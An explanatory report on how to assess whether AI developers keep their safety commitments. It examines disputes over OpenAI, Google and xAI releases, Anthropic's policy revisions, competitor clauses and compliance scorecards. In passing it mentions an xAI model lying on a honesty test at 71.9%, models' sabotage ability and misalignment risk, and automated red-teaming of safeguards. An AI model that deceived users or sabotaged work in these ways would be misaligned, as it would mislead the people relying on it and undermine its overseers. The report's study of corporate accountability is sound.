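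OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated High in cybersecurity. If a model at that level is used in "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model causing harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

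OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI had explained that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

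The critics have the better case on the wording. The phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same view.

OpenAI has a stronger argument in an appendix. A company can meet the standard for misalignment by showing that a model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. A lack of autonomy could therefore meet the standard, even if it doesn't exempt the model from it. The argument's weakness is its evidence. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model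 had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The charge also has a gap. The requirement applies to large-scale internal use, so critics need to show that OpenAI's staff were using the model widely, not just that OpenAI released it to customers. They probably were, but nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to confirm it. The charge remains disputed, although the critics have the stronger reading of the text.

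### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. According to Gallagher, Deep Think scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations" and was satisfied with the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

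That inference is plausible but unproven. Comparing the two scores also exaggerates the change, because one is for a special mode and the other is for the ordinary model. A fair comparison would use the previous version of Deep Think, with scores from Google's announcements or from ARC Prize, which runs the test. Still, a jump of this size would make it hard for Google to deny a material increase.

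Even so, the rule that Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate the model, while the question was whether Google had published the results. If the second reply is true, Google met the duty to evaluate, but outsiders have seen no results and so can't tell whether it complied. The exchange shows why it is worth asking a company twice, preferably more narrowly the second time. The next questions here would be which model Deep Think was running on and on what date Google tested it.

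### Grok Code Fast 1

The clearest apparent breach is xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit of 50% for lying on the MASK test. Gallagher reports that xAI released the model one week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

If the framework has no exception for coding models, the verdict is "not met." Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act as agents, as coding models often do. That is a good argument against an exception, but compliance depends only on whether xAI had written one. xAI might have a better defense in the "may utilize" wording that METR found in its framework, but by using it xAI would concede that its limit was never binding.

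The Midas Project brought this accusation, so an assessor should confirm both numbers in xAI's own documents before repeating them. Gallagher also appears to misstate a figure for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, writing that it had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The limit is on dishonesty, so a model that was honest 49% of the time would be dishonest 51% of the time and would fail. She presumably means a dishonesty rate of 49%, which would pass, but only xAI's own figures can confirm it.

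### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

The oldest of these cases shows why a verdict should include the date it was made. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised the White House. On April 2, 2025, it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published the report when Nolan and Kahn's article came out on April 9. It published a model card on April 16.

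On April 9, "not met so far" was a fair verdict. After Google published the model card a week later, it was disputed whether the delay had broken the promise, which set no deadline, and the missing adversarial testing results became the stronger complaint. Articles from early April are still accurate about what Google had done by then, but they don't support a claim that it never published a card.

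### Mistakes that recur

The easiest mistake is to judge a release by the wrong version of a rule. The risk tiers did not exist until May 2026, so they don't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. Once OpenAI finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework, people will be tempted to judge Astra by the new text, which may be stricter or more lenient than the one that applied in September. xAI's rules changed only days before it released Grok Code Fast 1. Two weeks before the release, the company had only its placeholder draft from February.

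Silence is a breach only when the company promised to publish that particular information and the time for doing so has passed. Critics also treat silence as a breach in other cases. Nolan and Kahn, for example, wrote that Google was "potentially in violation" of its Seoul pledge to explain how outsiders help to assess its models, because it did not answer questions about whether British or American government testers had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the pledge did not oblige Google to explain this to a reporter that week. In such cases, the assessor should record the unanswered question, with its date, and mark the duty unknowable. Assuming that a company did something because nobody has shown that it didn't is just as wrong.

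The opposite mistake is to accept a company's later reading of its own text. OpenAI explained the autonomy condition in the system card for the model that would have needed the safeguards, and xAI announced an exception for coding models after releasing one that exceeded its limit. A company may well know what it meant by a rule, but the public could rely only on what it wrote. An exception should therefore count only if a careful reader could have found it in the framework the day before the release. Otherwise, the company has in effect changed the rule. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides on them. OpenAI could have used that procedure before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

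## Tracking changes to the promises

A company that properly amends a rule has not broken it. An assessor who checks each release only against the rules in force that day could therefore give full marks to a company that rewrites every difficult promise just before it applies. To catch this, the assessor has to compare versions of the rules.

The assessor first needs dated copies of the policy, because a company can replace a file without changing its web address. The next step is to go through the old version and mark whether the company kept each promise, removed it, narrowed it (so that it covers fewer models, threats or people) or made it conditional on something else, such as what rivals do. The assessor should search the new version for added promises only after this, because someone who starts with the new text can miss the promises that were removed. For every change, the assessor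 should also note whether the company announced it, what reason it gave, and which model it released soon afterwards.

Anthropic (2026) makes changes fairly easy to track by keeping every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one page, several of them with a redline (a copy with the changes marked). But reading only its summaries is not enough to catch all the changes. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It disclosed this in the changelog inside the policy, but its web page describes the revision as "minor updates" and omits the dropped commitment. Version 3.0, which changed the most, has no redline, and its changelog entry is two sentences with a link.

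### The pause commitment and what replaced it

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

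The commitment always had an exception, and GovAI traces how it broadened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and did not list the broader wording in its changelog for version 2.0. Many readers believed that the commitment to pause was unconditional.

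Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. These are the main changes:

| Before | Version 3.0 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training and release if safeguards fall short | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors at the same level have strong safety measures | Made conditional |
| Keep ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | The same, whatever rivals do | Kept |
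| Protect the weights of later models from state-backed thieves | A recommendation for the whole industry | Removed as a company duty |
| Show how it has contained the risks once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | No such duty, and a much higher threshold for AI research | Removed |
| Cover radiological and nuclear weapons | Covers chemical and biological weapons only | Narrowed |
| No separate threshold for sabotage by models | Report on models' ability and tendency to commit sabotage | Added |
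| No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months | Added |

"Made conditional" needs a qualification, since the footnote had already made the pause conditional in principle. The new policy changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same, or if it is clearly ahead.

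Both of Anthropic's duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Neither duty commits Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation.

The most substantial addition is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the total risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead. It must also admit when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. The goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic met one in April 2026 simply by launching some research projects. Another required an automated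 system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October, almost three months early.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone.

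Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has similarly defended the change by saying that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

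Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, credits the old rule with a success at ASL-3, where it got many teams with other priorities to cooperate on making models hard to trick. But staff generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought that models might need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to get there in time without pausing, possibly for years. Otherwise, staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the rule would not apply soon. He also complained of the pressure on the people assessing each model, who knew that finding a dangerous ability could halt the company.

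Karnofsky is defending his own work, but this part of his account doesn't flatter Anthropic. If the pressure was that strong, outsiders have reason to re-examine the company's earlier findings that its models fell short of a threshold. But companies don't always give in to such pressure. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" even though its framework required it to halt development of such a model.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. Some say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people made career decisions because of it. They think a promise means little if the company can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.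 The footnote supports Anthropic on the exact text, but it is a weak defence of the main sentence, which contained no hint of an exception.

GovAI also worries about losing the signal that a pause would have sent, since everyone would have understood that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. The Future of Life Institute's panel has also criticised companies for weakening their pause pledges.

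GovAI nevertheless came to favour the change, after comparing it with pausing and falling behind, and with keeping the promise and then invoking the exception. But there were options in between. GovAI itself suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for releasing any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have promised a short, fixed delay, which would have put it at much less of a disadvantage than an open-ended pause.

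### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the policy did not require it. It also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as an expert-backed team. Now it must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is harder. But the potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it, which makes that part of the threshold easier to reach.

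The July revision was also mixed. Anthropic must now disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It also decided not to count AI research as automated if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but it means Anthropic could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

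Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has its own list of policy changes, which an assessor can compare with the changelog. The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not cover development. Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he wants to slow it down.

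The pause shows that a company can hold back models after dropping a general promise to do so. The new policy may even have required it, if Anthropic had concluded that it had a highly capable model and a clear lead. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. An assessor should ask which part. Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but if the policy required this one, Anthropic needs a strong argument that the risk is contained before ending it, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

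### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old footnote was a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. These clauses rely on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, which examines these clauses, GovAI considers it generally sensible to measure marginal risk but has doubts about using competitors' models as the baseline.

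Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models. A's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and B's stop 95%. An attacker who knows this will use B's model and succeed 5% of the time. If A weakens its safeguards to match B's, the attacker still succeeds 5% of the time, but A's honest customers, such as biologists, get fewer mistaken refusals. A's extra protection therefore seems to have inconvenienced those customers without reducing the attacker's chance of success.

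The argument depends on the attacker using only one model. An attacker who tries both, with an independent chance of success on each, succeeds about 6% of the time before A's change and almost 10% after it. The argument also fails if B later repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, because A's model will still be available with weaker safeguards. It hardly applies to the risk of a model causing harm on its own initiative, because B's carelessness doesn't make A's model safer. If each company's model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 2%.

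Even when the argument holds, using it repeatedly can lower standards for everyone. Suppose both companies have a competitor clause and regard a difference of one percentage point as too small to matter. A drops from 99% to 94%, just below B. B can now point to A as the weaker company, so it drops to 93%. A then goes to 92%, B to 91%, A to 90% and B to 89%. Each step adds only one point to the attacker's chance of success with the weaker model, but the six steps raise it from 5% to 11%. Both companies can truthfully say that they only responded to a rival. This is a ratchet, because the clause lets each company follow the other down but doesn't require either to go back up.

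GovAI calls such gradual erosion a "boiling frog" effect. It also warns of a sudden version, in which one company's defection causes many others to lower their safeguards at once. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards.

How far safeguards can fall depends heavily on the clause's wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows an adjustment only if OpenAI confirms that a rival has released or developed such a model, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that it will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If A and B both had that last condition, A could drop to blocking 96% of attempts, and B could not then lower its own safeguards because it would have no weaker rival. But if a third company released an equally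 capable model that blocked only 60% of attempts, A and B could both drop to just above 60%, unless they honestly applied the condition about overall risk.

Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that greatly reduces the main risks, if adopting it would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release while it catches up. An assessor who finds a competitor clause should therefore record the lowest level of safeguards it permits and whether the company must restore its own safeguards once the competitor improves.

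### One document for the public and one for the law

Besides their best-known policies, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, both for legal purposes. An assessor who tracks only a company's best-known policy may therefore misread a change.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a reference to cyber operations, which Anthropic had only been assessing. GovAI found no explanation in the new text. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic has to address them in whatever framework it uses to comply with the state's law. An assessor needs to check that framework before calling the change a removal, because comparing only the two versions of the policy might suggest that Anthropic no longer manages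 these risks.

If only the Frontier Compliance Framework counts under California's law, the promises in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy are less secure, because Anthropic could drop one without triggering the legal duty to publish and justify the change. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version of the policy by the date it takes effect and to log the differences, but it could change that promise too.

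A reasonable argument for having separate voluntary and legal documents is that if every voluntary promise became legally binding, companies would have a reason to promise only what the law requires. The danger is that the most demanding promises are in the voluntary document, which is also easier to cut. A simple precaution is to list every duty and note whether it appears in the voluntary document, the legal one or both. A duty that disappears from the legal document has become weaker, even if the company hasn't changed the voluntary one.

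OpenAI's two documents share some definitions, as the dispute over Astra's missing risk tiers showed. If OpenAI changes a definition in only one, the same model could be at the top level under one document and below it under the other.

That could happen soon. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. It does not appear to have released a new version by early December.

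The rewrite deserves close attention because several of the old rules have already been tested. OpenAI has had a Critical model and kept developing it, so any change to the duty to halt development will affect a rule that already has practical consequences. The same is true of the misalignment safeguards in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI writes its autonomy condition into the new text, that will clarify the rule for future models, but it won't show that the old rule contained the condition. The new version might also be stricter, for example by defining the Critical security standard that outsiders could not find in September or by publishing the pass marks for OpenAI's safeguards.

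### Telling learning from retreat

When companies weaken a rule, they often say they are applying what they have learned, and sometimes they are right. It is useful to check whether the company gave its reason before the rule started to constrain it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment does fairly well on this test. Anthropic had made the competitive argument in a footnote 16 months earlier, and it changed the policy before any of its models needed ASL-4 safeguards.

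Other changes came much closer to when the rule applied. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it made the exclusion because few employees could steal a model, and because a trick for getting past the safeguards was a likelier route to a biological weapon. That may well be true, but Karnofsky has since said that protecting the weights from skilled employees would have been unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that the deadline also influenced the decision.

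Another close case is Anthropic's commitment to explain how it had contained the risks of AI that could do a junior researcher's work. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, which partly served the same purpose.

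It also matters whether new evidence supports the change. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. This looks more like learning than retreat, because Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline and had a year's experience to draw on. That interpretation would be more convincing if outsiders could see that the tests had improved.

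The evidence for version 3.0 is weaker. To show how hard the higher security levels were to reach, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". RAND published the report in 2024, before Anthropic wrote versions 2.0 to 2.2. That judgment also concerns RAND's fifth and highest security level, while the standard Anthropic turned into a recommendation was roughly the fourth. The inconclusive laboratory trial was new, but it is a better reason to rewrite an ambiguous threshold than to drop the pause.

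A company may also replace a rule, and the replacement should protect people about as well as the original did. Risk Reports give outsiders more information than they had before, but a report cannot stop a release. The closest replacement for the pause is the rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve decisions that rely heavily on rivals' risks. They could refuse, but the policy does not specify when they should.

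Over time, a company's revisions should tighten some rules as well as loosen others. A company that is learning will sometimes find that its rules were too weak, so a series of revisions that only loosens them is a bad sign. Anthropic's revisions since February pass this test, because they give the trust new powers while narrowing access for staff. But counting the changes in each direction is a poor measure, since a company can add a dozen small reporting duties in the same year that it removes its only duty to stop.

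## Scoring companies across all their commitments

An assessor who checks one release or one revision can judge only a few of one company's promises. To compare several companies on all their promises, the assessor needs a scorecard, which converts the result of each check into points and combines the points into a total or a grade.

Scoring companies takes five steps. The assessor writes the indicators (specific questions that evidence can answer), gathers evidence on each company, gives points for each answer, decides how much each indicator counts, and combines the results. Two careful assessors can make different choices at any step and rank the same companies differently.

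### The White House commitments

In the fullest study of compliance so far, Wang and colleagues broke all eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. They read the companies' policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted only what a company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They argue this is fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

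The researchers usually required specific evidence before giving a company a point. Salesforce said its bug bounty program encouraged outsiders to report flaws, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted that material as public reporting and required something beyond public disclosure for the information-sharing points. They were more generous when a commitment was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

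OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, but this doesn't show that joining makes a company behave better, because membership earned most of the points for sharing information about risks. Some other signatories also hardly develop models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

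The study's average score is 53.3% in the results section of the published paper, and that is the figure to cite. In an earlier text, Wang and colleagues gave 52.3%. The average rose when they increased five of the 480 scores, three for Palantir and one each for Salesforce and Scale AI. The 54% in the published abstract seems to be a rounding error, and the conference's web page for the paper still has the old abstract with 52%.

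The same revision changes the study's best-known finding. The abstract gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Palantir's three extra points were all for this commitment. They raise the average to 22.9%, the figure in the published results, and leave ten companies at zero. This commitment still has the lowest average.

### How much each question counts

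Wang and colleagues gave every indicator one point, so topics with more indicators count for more. The White House text yields seven indicators on public reporting, three on the security of model weights and two on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Reporting therefore makes up almost a quarter of the total and security a tenth.

An assessor could instead weight the eight commitments equally. The average across companies would then fall from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft (74%) would overtake Google (72%) for third place, even though neither company had acted differently.

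Neither method reflects how much harm a broken promise could do. A company loses one point for failing to describe the appropriate uses of its model, and the same for having no program to detect employees who might steal it. Most people worried about severe risks would count the second failure more heavily. But an assessor who does so has to justify the weights, and a company that dislikes its score can dispute them. A sensible compromise is to publish the total under two or three weightings and treat companies as tied if their order changes between them.

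Some indicators affect the average score but not the ranking, because all the companies scored the same on them. Every company got the points for reporting its models' capabilities and for belonging to a forum that shares information, and none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### When evidence is missing

Wang and colleagues score a practice zero when they find no evidence of it, whether the company neglected it or kept it private. This choice makes a large difference to the scores.

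Adobe got 11 of the 30 points, or 37%. The researchers found no relevant evidence for ten of the 19 indicators it failed, and evidence they judged insufficient for the other nine. Excluding the ten indicators without evidence would raise Adobe's score to 11 out of 20, or 55%. If Adobe had done all ten things without publishing anything about them, its true score would be 21 out of 30, or 70%. The public evidence is therefore compatible with any score from 37% to 70%, even if the researchers judged every document correctly.

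Leaving out the blanks assumes that Adobe does as well in private as it does in public. That assumption is probably too favorable, because companies have more reason to publish their good practices than their bad ones. It also rewards concealment, since a company that would get a zero for admitting it had no insider-threat program could have the question removed by saying nothing. Counting blanks as zero avoids this, provided readers understand that OpenAI's 83%, for example, is the share of promises it has shown evidence of keeping, not necessarily the share it kept.

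Giving companies points for questions that don't apply to them can inflate their scores. The White House commitments include marking AI-generated audio and images. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce either, but Wang and colleagues gave them the four points for marking anyway. Apple, which does make such models, got zero on those indicators and four points overall. A company that made no such models and earned no other points would have tied with it. Dropping questions that don't apply would be better. A company with nine of the other 26 points would then score 35%, instead of 43% under the study's rule.

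### The Seoul pledge

The Midas Project (2025) reviewed the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments just after the commitments' February 2025 deadline and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

The Midas Project's letter grades reflect the quality of a company's rules as well as its compliance. If ten companies fell short, the other six had publicly fulfilled every part, yet none of them got an A. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, The Midas Project found, had set vague and incomplete risk thresholds. A company could therefore keep all its pledges and still get a B- because its rules were weak. For someone who wants to know only whether a company kept its word, the count of ten is a better guide than the grades.

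The review is also a snapshot from one month. Some companies that missed the deadline, such as xAI, have since published a framework, so an assessor should describe them as late.

### The AI Safety Index

The scorecard with the widest scope is the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Keeping promises is only part of what it measures. For example, Current Harms includes safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use, while Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

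The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used investigative journalism as well as the companies' own documents, and they sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (a Chinese developer) replied. The other four, including xAI, did not, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains that matched their expertise. They had a grading scale but no fixed weights, so each could decide which indicators within a domain mattered most. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is zero, and a plus or minus moves the value by about 0.3. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains.

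| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
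| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its safety framework because the panel found it more detailed than the others and credited its commitments to outside review.

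The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, urging the public to take action on AI. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The outside panel sets the grades, which gives some protection against bias, but the institute chooses the experts, the questions and the evidence they see. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin sided with OpenAI's critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose that ban.

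Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Companies that don't reply lose credit on this indicator, and they are also at a disadvantage because the panel has less evidence about them.

### Recomputing the grades

A reader can test the index by averaging each company's letter grades. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. OpenAI's grades average 2.10, compared with a published score of 2.28.

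Both results are too low, probably because the institute rounds down when it converts averages to letters. The overall grades in its table fit that rule. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so it gets a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B- and lift xAI and DeepSeek to a D-, leaving only Mistral with an F. The institute's rounding therefore determines two of the index's headline results, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed.

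The institute gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text, and Axios reported the C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its grade fell only if the C is correct.

The next test is to leave out a domain. Someone interested in how companies prepare for severe risks might drop Current Harms, which covers problems as different as privacy and benchmark scores. The results, using the letters, are:

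| Company | Published score | Recomputed from letters | Without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI, as it would if the reader dropped any other single domain. But xAI moves above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which falls to 0.48. Z.ai had earned half its points in Current Harms, where xAI got an F after its Grok model reportedly produced sexual images of minors.

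However, the rounded letter grades are too coarse to confirm that new order. If the institute did round down, Z.ai's true score without Current Harms would be between 0.66 and 0.72, and xAI's between 0.64 and 0.78. xAI's lower rank depends on Current Harms, but because these ranges overlap, we can't conclude that xAI is better on the other five domains.

Averaging also lets a high grade in one domain make up for a low grade in another. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety, although telling the public about a risk doesn't control it. If a company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and every other company would fail. That rule is probably too harsh for a general comparison, but it makes more sense for someone who thinks one serious failure could cause a catastrophe however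 well the company does elsewhere.

### The objection that scorecards measure disclosure

Scorecards based on public evidence favour companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company could raise its grade by exaggerating. California's ban on misleading safety statements now gives large developers a reason not to exaggerate, but the institute's index also covers companies in China and France.

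The bias may be strongest for Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that it scored companies on practices like self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less need for rules of their own. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain. This helps reviewers interpret the evidence, but they still lack any evidence that a company never published.

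Wang and colleagues reply that companies that made such prominent promises should expect the public to ask for proof. For each of their three indicators on model weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Wang and colleagues also praise a page where Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page takes little work, and more than a year after signing, a company has little excuse for not having one.

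This is a good defence of scoring disclosure, but a disclosure score still doesn't measure compliance. An assessor can show the difference by reporting the blanks separately. Adobe's result would then be "11 shown, 9 with insufficient evidence, 10 blank", which is much more informative than 37%.

### The objection that reviewers disagree

The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 75.6% of the questions. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the questions, so the scorers were only about midway between guessing and full agreement. They then settled each disagreement with their colleagues and published a reason for every score, so a company can check why it didn't get a point.

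The index is harder to check in this way. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so a domain grade of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. The comments show that reviewers sometimes read the same evidence differently. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

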